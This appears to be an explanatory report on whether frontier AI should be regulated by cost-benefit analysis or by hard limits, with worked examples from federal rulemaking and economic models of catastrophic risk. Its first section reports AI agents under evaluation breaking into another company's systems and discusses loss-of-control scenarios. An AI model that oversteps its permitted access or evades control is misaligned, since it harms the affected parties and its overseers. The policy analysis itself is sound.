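# Cost-Benefit Balancing or Hard Constraints in the Regulation of Frontier AI

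## The question, the harms at stake and four ways to decide

Regulators have two broad ways to decide about a dangerous technology. They can use cost-benefit analysis, which means estimating the technology's costs and benefits and choosing the policy whose expected benefits exceed its expected costs by the most. Or they can adopt a hard constraint, a limit that nobody may cross however large the benefit. Governments have tried both in regulating chemicals, drugs, air pollution, nuclear power and aviation. Anyone who regulates frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now faces the same choice, and it is harder because the worst harms in dispute may be improbable, enormous and irreversible.

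Unlike AI that does a single job, such as filtering spam, a general-purpose model can write software, answer questions in virology and operate a computer for its user. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's governor, uses "frontier" for the most capable of these models, so the boundary shifts as models improve. California's law on frontier models, SB 53 (text in AGORA, 2025), sets a fixed threshold. It covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of such developers at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

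### The harms in dispute

Much of the documented harm from AI is familiar, such as fraud, faulty code and bad medical advice. The argument over hard limits is mostly about two much larger harms.

One harm is mass-casualty misuse, in which a person uses a model to help build a weapon, usually a biological or chemical one in these discussions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compiled by more than 100 independent experts, presents mixed evidence. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Small early trials found that models helped people little or no more than the internet alone. A later trial found that models without the usual safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stood in for acquiring a bioweapon. A novice would still have to obtain equipment and materials and make the procedures work. In 2025 several developers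 added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices, which does not show that they would.

The other harm is loss of human control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring it will detect the danger in time. The *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, judged that existing systems fell short of the abilities required.

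In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, by a United Nations body called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), found that three conditions had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and nobody was hurt. The incident is good evidence that these conditions can occur together, but much weaker evidence about how often they would lead to a catastrophe.

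SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. This definition covers both an accident with 51 victims and human extinction, and there is no particular reason to expect one method of deciding to suit both.

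### Probability, expected value and irreversibility

Safety engineers usually define risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adopts this definition for frontier AI. For aircraft engines, the probability can be estimated from a long record of failures. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so a figure like 1 in 10,000 expresses somebody's degree of belief, however strong or weak the evidence for it.

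Expected value combines the two quantities by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $10, which is the average loss over many repetitions. This makes expected value a natural guide for an insurer with a million policies, but a less obvious one for a society that takes a gamble once and may not survive it.

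The case for waiting depends partly on which mistakes can be reversed. A regulator who holds back a safe model can allow its release next year, but may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous one. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because anyone can download their files and no developer can recall them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework, which covers only catastrophic outcomes that are also "instantaneous or irremediable". But delay can also do irreversible harm. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died a few years before a cure for his disease arrived.

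The risk of catastrophe accumulates over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays at *h* per year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that one happens. Risk also accumulates across separate decisions. A hundred independent releases, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, carry a combined chance of about 1 in 100. A regulator who assesses releases one at a time could approve all hundred without considering the combined risk.

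### Four ways to decide

Cost-benefit analysis expresses every effect of a policy in one unit, usually money, weights it by its probability and favours the policy with the largest expected surplus of benefits over costs. It values deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Governments routinely use this method, according to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) on the economist Charles Jones's work on AI risk.

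The precautionary principle is a family of principles that allow or require action against serious harm before the harm is scientifically established. A strict version uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probability. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) recommends maximin for AI because experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe that they cannot measure with any precision.

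Under a rights-based approach, the decision depends on whether anyone exposed to the risk could reasonably object to bearing it. Larger gains for other people do not cancel a valid objection.

A numerical risk limit sets the maximum probability of a stated harm over a stated period. An activity that exceeds the limit may not go ahead, whatever its benefits. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a way to derive such limits for AI. For misuse, it bases them on expected harm, so a fixed limit can be calculated in much the same way as a cost-benefit analysis.

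### An invented release decision

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A company wants to release a model that will bring $500 billion of benefits. The release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million people. A statistical life is worth $10 million.

The expected number of deaths is 100 million divided by 10,000, which is 10,000. At $10 million each, the expected loss is $100 billion. The benefits exceed this loss by $400 billion, so cost-benefit analysis allows release. But if a $50 billion safeguard would remove the risk entirely, the analysis would require the company to use it, because preventing the $100 billion expected loss would raise the surplus to $450 billion. If the same safeguard cost $150 billion, it would fail the test, and the company could release the model without it.

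A ceiling of one in a million forbids release because the risk is a hundred times too high. The $500 billion doesn't change that result, and neither would $500 trillion. The company can release only if it reduces the risk, so it would have to buy the safeguard even at $150 billion, which wastes $50 billion by the cost-benefit calculation.

Maximin compares only the worst case of each option. If the company releases the model, 100 million people may die. If it does not, the world forgoes $500 billion and the model kills nobody. Maximin therefore forbids release, even if the chance of those deaths is one in ten billion. This result depends on there being no risk of catastrophe from withholding the model. If the model were the only means of stopping a pandemic that might kill 100 million people, the worst cases would be equally bad and maximin would give no guidance.

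On a rights view, the total matters less than who bears the risk and who receives the benefit. With eight billion people in the world and victims struck at random, each person faces a 1 in 800,000 chance of death. At $10 million per statistical life, that risk is valued at $12.50, while an equal share of the benefits would be $62.50. Someone who receives that share has a fairly weak complaint, but someone who receives nothing has a stronger one, especially if the company could have bought the $50 billion safeguard and chose not to. Plain cost-benefit analysis gives the same answer regardless of how the gains are divided between the company's customers and everyone else.

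Changing the probability shows where the numerical approaches diverge:

| Chance of killing 100 million people | Expected loss | Cost-benefit analysis | Ceiling of one in a million | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | forbids release | forbids release | forbids release |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | allows release | forbids release | forbids release |
| 1 in 10 million | $100 million | allows release | allows release | forbids release |

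Cost-benefit analysis weighs against release once the probability exceeds 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 10 million, the ceiling becomes the laxer rule, because the company has met it and doesn't have to do anything more. Cost-benefit analysis still requires any safeguard that removes the remaining risk for less than $100 million.

All of this takes the 1 in 10,000 as given, and in practice that is the number nobody has.

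### The reason for a rule and its form

The standard of justification, meaning the reason a regulator adopts a rule, is separate from the rule's form, which may be a ban, a cap, a tax or a case-by-case test. A regulator may therefore adopt a ban after weighing its costs and benefits.

At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the invented model has an expected loss of $1 trillion, against $500 billion of benefits. If a regulator believes that every model of a certain kind carries about that risk, and that inspecting each one would be expensive and rarely turn up an exception, then the policy with the largest expected surplus is a flat ban on the whole kind. The case for the ban rests entirely on costs and benefits, even if its text mentions neither.

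Real proposals combine the two in the same way. Tokson defends maximin, one of the most rigid rules, on the ground that it can maximise welfare under uncertainty. SB 53's opening findings adopt the California report's principle that AI policy should balance benefits against material risks. Yet its operative clauses impose fixed duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days, however beneficial the model. A rights standard could lead to case-by-case hearings for the people exposed.

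Someone can favor cost-benefit analysis and still support a ban or other strict regulation. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. Jones holds that even a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI justifies action on a large economic scale.

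### Why the choice is live in late 2026

Leaders of AI companies have begun to ask for limits on their own industry. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and for companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress. His reasoning weighs benefits against harms. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet.

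In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced plans for a federal law that would require safety frameworks and create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI used the language of a hard constraint in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human ability, and wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

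## How cost-benefit analysis works and what it assumes

If Congress passes a law like the one Jacobs's office outlined, a federal agency will have to write the detailed rules. The White House will expect a cost-benefit analysis of the large rules unless the law requires the agency to decide some other way.

That expectation comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which still governs federal rulemaking. It directs agencies to adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs, and to prefer the approach with the largest net benefit. According to *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a federal guide for agencies, a full analysis is required for any rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, and for rules that would materially harm an industry, jobs, public health or the environment. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA),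 part of the White House budget office, reviews the analysis. OIRA's manual for these analyses is Circular A-4. The order applies only to agencies, so California's legislature could pass SB 53 without one.

### A regulatory analysis step by step

Automatic brakes for heavy trucks are a convenient example because most of the numbers in a real analysis would come from crash records. All the figures below are invented except the value of a statistical life.

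The agency starts with a baseline, a forecast of the world without the rule. Some manufacturers would fit the brakes anyway, so the agency does not count the benefits from those trucks as benefits of the rule. Suppose that 300 people a year would die in relevant crashes involving new trucks without the brakes.

Under Circular A-4, the agency should next compare several options, normally including one stricter and one milder than the one it prefers. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency skips this step. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of a ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not properly assessed the costs of milder measures.

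For each option, the agency then estimates the effects and their probabilities. If the brakes prevent 30% of the 300 deaths, fitting them to all new heavy trucks avoids 90 deaths a year. Nobody knows which 90 people these are, and the true number might be 60 or 120 in a given year. The agency multiplies the expected number by $14.2 million per death.

| Option | Deaths avoided per year | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit | Cost per death avoided |
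|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest new trucks only | 50 | $710 million | $300 million | $410 million | $6.0 million |
| All new heavy trucks | 90 | $1,278 million | $700 million | $578 million | $7.8 million |
| All new trucks, and refit old ones | 110 | $1,562 million | $1,500 million | $62 million | $13.6 million |

All three options have benefits that exceed their costs, but the agency should choose the middle one, which has the largest net benefit. Refitting old trucks as well would cost another $800 million and prevent 20 more deaths, or $40 million per death prevented.

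The agency also has to test how much the answer depends on its guesses. If the brakes prevent only 15% of deaths, the middle option avoids 45 deaths, worth $639 million, and the rule's costs exceed its benefits by $61 million a year.

### When a benefit or a probability is missing

Cost-effectiveness analysis doesn't require a value of a statistical life. Phillips-Robins (2022) explains in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that the agency fixes a target in advance and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. If Congress has ordered 90 fewer truck deaths a year, the agency can compare brakes with speed limiters and driver training without putting a dollar value on a death. But the method can't choose the target. Ranking the options in the table by cost per death avoided puts the mildest first, at $6 million, even though going further would prevent 40 more deaths at $10 million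 each.

When regulators can't estimate the probability of a harm, they can use break-even analysis to calculate how likely the harm must be for a rule's expected benefits to equal its costs. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for anti-terrorism rules, and the law professor Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defends it in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014).

Suppose that a security rule for AI developers would cost $2 billion a year, and that the harm in question is an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people. At $14.2 million per death the loss is $1.42 trillion. The rule breaks even if

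reduction in annual probability = $2 billion ÷ $1.42 trillion ≈ 0.0014, or about 1 in 710.

If the rule would halve the chance of an attack, that chance has to be at least 1 in 355 a year without the rule. A regulator who could never defend a precise estimate may still be able to say whether the chance is above or below 1 in 355.

The assumption that the rule would halve the risk was also a guess. If the rule removes only 1% of the risk, it breaks even only if the probability of an attack without it is at least about 14% a year, much higher than if it halved the risk. A break-even figure is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of how well the rule works, and for AI safeguards that estimate may be as hard to obtain as the probability of the attack.

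### Where the $14.2 million comes from

The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. It adjusts the figure for changes in prices and real incomes. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that in the 1960s and 1970s agencies based the number on the earnings a person would lose by dying, which made a retired person's life worth almost nothing.

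The modern method starts from choices people make about small risks. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions two kinds, which jobs they take and which products they buy. Imagine two jobs that match in skill, hours and location, except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers each year and pays $1,420 more. Then

value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk = $1,420 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.2 million.

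Real jobs differ in many ways at once, so economists fit an equation to data on thousands of workers:

annual wage = *a* + *b* × (annual risk of death) + *c* × (education, experience, industry and so on) + error.

The coefficient *b* is the value of a statistical life, since it measures how much pay rises with fatal risk when the other listed factors stay equal. Purchases can also be used to estimate this value. Someone who pays $280 for a device that cuts their chance of dying by 1 in 50,000 values the reduction at a rate of at least $14 million per life, since they might have been willing to pay more.

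This assumes that workers know the risks and could have taken other jobs. If dangerous jobs attract people who mind danger less, or who have no better offer, *b* will be too low for everyone else.

It is also a rate for small risks. A worker who accepts $1,420 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death won't accept $14.2 million for certain death. The hypothetical model release in the previous section exposed each person to a risk of 1 in 800,000, which is small enough for such a rate to be meaningful. Wage data offer very little guidance on a technology with a one in ten chance of killing everybody.

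### Discounting and the dispute over Circular A-4

Costs often come early and benefits late, so agencies convert both into present values. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years, at a discount rate *r*, has a present value of *B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*. The choice of rate matters enormously over long periods:

| A $1 billion benefit arriving in | At 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | $131 million | $412 million | $552 million |
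| 100 years | $1.2 million | $52 million | $138 million |

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 instructs agencies to discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. The lower rate approximates how people trade consumption now against consumption later, which the Office of Management and Budget inferred from returns on government bonds. The higher rate approximates the return on private investment.

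In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the circular. The new text cut the default rate to 2%, gave guidance on analysing who gains and who loses from a rule, and explained when agencies may count effects outside the United States, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Bergeson and Hutton, two writers on chemicals regulation, describe the method for setting the rate as almost identical to that of 2003, with updated numbers, which makes the cut less radical than it looks. Public Citizen (2023), an advocacy group, had backed a lower draft rate of 1.7%, arguing that a high rate gives more weight to companies' short-term compliance costs than to the long-term protection of the public.

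The revision barely came into use. It was to cover most final rules from 1 January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*, 2023). On 31 January, President Trump ordered its withdrawal in Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), and the budget office restored the 2003 text on 12 February. Two months later, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also restored the 1992 Circular A-94, the source of the 7% rate. The White House's list of budget-office memoranda showed no further change to Circular A-4 up to the summer of 2026. Cordes (2026), one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still supports an update, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

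For AI, the rule about effects on foreigners may matter more than the discount rate. Under the 2003 text, agencies are to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report other effects separately. The invented release decision had an expected cost of $100 billion, spread across the world's population, so a $50 billion safeguard was well worth its cost. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so counting only Americans reduces the expected cost to about $4 billion. The safeguard then fails by a wide margin, even though the danger is the same.

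Executive Order 14192 also added a regulatory budget that counts costs but not benefits, so it isn't cost-benefit analysis. For each new rule, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the total added cost of the rules that agencies finalised in fiscal year 2025 had to be well below zero. The truck-brake rule could violate these requirements despite a net benefit of $578 million a year. The order exempts national security regulations, which might include some rules on frontier AI.

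### Putting lives and money on one scale

The political scientist Steven Kelman attacked the practice in *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981). He imagines an old man in Nazi Germany who wonders whether to speak out against the regime. The man would lose his pension and change nothing, so the costs exceed the benefits, yet speaking out may still be right. Kelman also thinks that putting a price on some things lowers their value, because people value them partly by refusing to sell them. He adds that what people do as shoppers or employees may be a poor guide to what they want from the law as citizens.

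Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, make a related point in *Priceless* (2004). A miner who takes extra pay for extra danger has agreed to the risk. It doesn't follow that a factory may expose its neighbours to the same danger whenever the benefits exceed the costs, because the neighbours never agreed to it. A single value of a statistical life doesn't account for this difference.

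Sunstein replies, in *Valuing Life* (2014) and elsewhere, that the number is a price for a small risk, not for a person, and that regulators can't avoid pricing risks. Suppose refitting old trucks would cost $40 million per death avoided. An agency that declines to order the refit has decided that this is too much to spend, and one that orders it has decided that the money is worth spending. Either decision implies a bound on the value the agency places on avoiding a death, even if it never states one. Unstated values will differ between agencies. If one agency orders the refit while another rejects a rule that would avoid deaths at $5 million each, moving $40 million from the refit to that rule would avoid eight deaths instead of one.

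In 1986, John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, published a much-cited table in which the cost per life saved varied across rules from about $100,000 to tens of billions of dollars. *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (Heinzerling, 1998) showed that agencies had never issued some of the most expensive rules, and that many of the extreme figures came from Morrall's own lower estimates of risk and from discounting deaths decades in the future. These problems weaken the evidence that real rules are wildly inconsistent, but they don't affect the logical point about implied prices.

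The logical point shows that every safety rule trades lives against other things. It doesn't show that the rate of exchange should always be the same, though its defenders sometimes want it to. A regulator could reasonably spend more to protect people from a danger that someone else forces on them than from one they accepted in return for pay. Sunstein's argument gives that regulator some reason to explain how much more, and why.

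### Winners who could pay but don't

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains or loses. The usual justification is the Kaldor-Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. The people whom the new brakes protect gain $1,278 million a year and truck owners lose $700 million, so the rule passes even though the truck owners receive no compensation. A stricter test, the Pareto test, requires that nobody end up worse off, and hardly any regulation would pass it.

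The objection is that hypothetical compensation doesn't help anyone. Adding up willingness to pay also favours the rich, who can offer more for the same improvement. Using one value of a statistical life for everybody removes some of this bias, and the 2023 circular let agencies also give more weight to poorer people's dollars. Under its suggested formula, a dollar to a household on half the median income counted as about $2.64 (2^1.4). Agencies lost that option when the whole revision was revoked.

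Some current critics of cost-benefit analysis would keep it for other kinds of regulation. Greg Leiserson of the Tax Law Center at New York University wants to exempt rules on taxes, Social Security and other transfers, in a proposal that the Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* announced for October 2026. Such rules are meant to move money from one group to another, and a method that only adds up the total is little help in deciding whether to do so. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes a version of this argument that Leiserson wrote with Kathleen Bryant in November.

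The law professors Matthew Adler and Eric Posner reject the Kaldor-Hicks test in *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006). They agree that the mere possibility of compensation makes nobody better off. They defend cost-benefit analysis as a practical way for agencies to estimate whether a rule raises people's overall welfare, arguing that adding up money values, with corrections, is more accurate and easier for outsiders to check than the alternatives. They also hold that welfare is only one moral consideration, so rights or fairness may outweigh it. This claim is much more modest than Kaldor and Hicks's and easier to defend. It also means that a favourable cost-benefit analysis can't by itself settle whether a company may expose the public to a lethal risk.

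### Discounting future people

At an annual discount rate of 7%, preventing one death today is worth as much as preventing 868 deaths a century from now. Ackerman and Heinzerling find this indefensible because a death is just as bad if it happens later.

Defenders of discounting answer that the discount applies to money, not to people. If $400 million would prevent a $1 billion loss in 30 years, the same $400 million invested at 7% would grow to about $3 billion, which would leave future people better off. Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin also showed in 1983 that a planner who discounts costs but not lives should put off every life-saving programme forever, because the planner can always save more lives by investing the money for another year.

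Both answers depend on conditions that may not hold in a catastrophe. Someone has to actually invest the $400 million and pass it on. Otherwise future people are compensated only in theory, as in the Kaldor-Hicks test. After an extinction, no one would be left to inherit the investment. Keeler and Cretin's planner also has to face the same opportunities each year, but if the disaster comes in year three, a planner who is still waiting saves nobody.

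Sunstein and the law professor Arden Rowell accept part of the objection in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits* (2007). They keep discounting for money but treat what the living owe to later generations as a separate question, which a discount rate cannot answer. Economists make a similar separation when they write the rate as

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*,

where *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and *δ* is a discount on later welfare simply because it is later. With growth of 2%, *η* of 1 and *δ* of zero, the rate is 2%, and it involves no disrespect to anyone born later. The moral objection applies to *δ*.

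The choice of discount rate matters less for deaths in the near future than for later ones. A death five years away counts 86% as much as a death today at a 3% discount rate, and 71% as much at 7%. Discounting could change the verdict on an AI catastrophe mostly by reducing the weight given to people who would otherwise have lived long afterwards.

### Effects that nobody counts

Compliance costs are already expressed in money. Benefits such as a protected ecosystem, a sense of security or a prevented disaster are much harder to quantify, and Ackerman and Heinzerling argue that unquantified benefits in practice count as zero.

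A recent case supports them. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Its earlier estimates had included premature deaths and asthma, according to Jacobo's *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (2026). The agency said its old practice had given the public "false precision and confidence", as quoted in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). EPA head Lee Zeldin promised that the agency would still consider lives saved, but the gas turbine rule that introduced the change contained no analysis of health benefits, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*.

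The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for valuing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that these air rules account for a dominant share of the lives that recent EPA regulations save. He thinks the change gives those lives a value of zero.

A defender of Sunstein's position could fairly call this a departure from cost-benefit analysis. An agency that doubts its estimate can publish a range, or work out how small the benefit would have to be for the rule's costs to exceed it. Both are standard practice, and neither leaves the benefit out of the analysis. Still, the episode shows how much the method depends on the officials who decide which effects get a number. Officials who find AI catastrophe estimates too speculative could leave them out in the same way, but they would still count the revenue that a company loses from a delayed release.

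As of 2022, no public regulatory analysis had tried to calculate the benefit of regulating a hostile or misaligned general AI, according to Phillips-Robins. Phillips-Robins wants agencies to attempt the calculation anyway, and to publish a written argument alongside the numbers whenever the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

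## What cost-benefit calculations say about catastrophic AI risk

Researchers outside government have attempted the calculation that Phillips-Robins wanted from agencies, and their answers differ widely. Two economists would turn down advanced AI if it had more than a 0.28% chance of killing everyone. A philosopher calculates that people alive today could gain from it even if that chance were 96%. All three add up expected gains and losses. Cost-benefit reasoning can therefore lead to very strict or very permissive conclusions about AI, depending on a few inputs.

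### What prevention is worth

Shulman and Thornley argue for more spending to prevent catastrophes using the ordinary federal method of cost-benefit analysis, and they count only American deaths. Some philosophers instead argue for such spending because an enormous number of people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley do not rely on this argument because they think it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and that voters would refuse to make them.

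They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% a decade. They then propose a package of measures that includes better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

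- Each American's risk of death falls by 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per statistical life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, its present value at a 7% discount rate is $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10, or $646 billion.

They chose the last two inputs to make the test hard to pass. At the time, $7 million was about the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and 7% is the highest discount rate in the federal guidance. The package's benefits still exceed its costs by $246 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit is $517 billion even if the calculation excludes everyone born later.

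The least well-supported input is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which nobody can check. But the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.062 points, so they could have overestimated its effect by more than half and still be right to recommend it. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

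The calculation is weaker evidence about AI than about pandemics. It includes at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the money goes to biosecurity. The case for pandemic spending can also draw on experience, whereas there is no comparable AI catastrophe to draw on. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

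Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, deals with AI alone. At $10 million per statistical life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. Jones turns this into a formula for *s*, the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *η* is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 per year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and an *η* of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

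His full model assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a decade. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $4.9 trillion a year at present, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation counts only the people alive now.

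Jones compares these sums with the pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Since most of his inputs are guesses, he also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact number but it was far above current spending.

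In a third of the simulations, though, the best amount to spend was zero. If the risk in the main model is 0.1% instead of 1%, Jones's planner spends nothing to reduce it, although a 0.1% chance of extinction means about 330,000 expected deaths in the United States alone. This happens because his formula for safety spending includes no cheap early successes, so $31 billion a year for a decade would remove only about 0.7% of the removable risk. If a few inexpensive measures could remove much more risk per dollar, some spending would be worthwhile even at 0.1%.

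Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce the risk. They assume that their package, which costs about $40 billion a year, would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's main model, the same spending would reduce it by about 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth as much. Neither figure comes from measurement, and the comparison is rough because their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war.

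Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes an even more optimistic assumption about safety research. In this model, a lab moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early in an 18-month burst of progress. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario built on judgements about risk, so they show what follows if safety research works well, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether it does.

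### How much risk faster growth can justify

In his spending model, Jones assumes that somebody will build the technology. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; a version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), he considered whether to use it at all. He supposed that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone at the start, and asked how large a chance a planner who cares about total well-being should accept.

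The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, which also entered the formula for the discount rate. Economists call this the curvature of utility, and Jones writes it as *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When *γ* is 2, an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone who is twice as rich, and well-being approaches a ceiling as income grows.

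When *γ* = 2, well-being per year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Jones chooses the 7 so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, which roughly matches the government's value of a statistical life. Well-being is therefore 6 for the average American today and would be 7 with infinite wealth, an increase of only a sixth.

Adding this up over all future years gives total welfare per person alive at the start:

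*W* = 7 ÷ (0.01 + *m*) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + *m* + *g*),

where *m* is the yearly death rate, *g* is the growth rate, and 0.01 is the discount rate minus the birth rate. Without AI, deaths are 1% a year and growth is 2%, so *W* is 350 − 25 = 325. Growth of 10% raises it to about 342. The planner should accept the gamble if the chance of survival times 342 exceeds 325, which means a risk of extinction below 4.9%. Infinite income tomorrow would raise *W* only to 350, and the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

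Jones's results for other values of *γ* show how much depends on it:

| Curvature, *γ* | Growth of 10% | Infinite income at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If *γ* is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite income. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of economics assumes *γ* is above 1.

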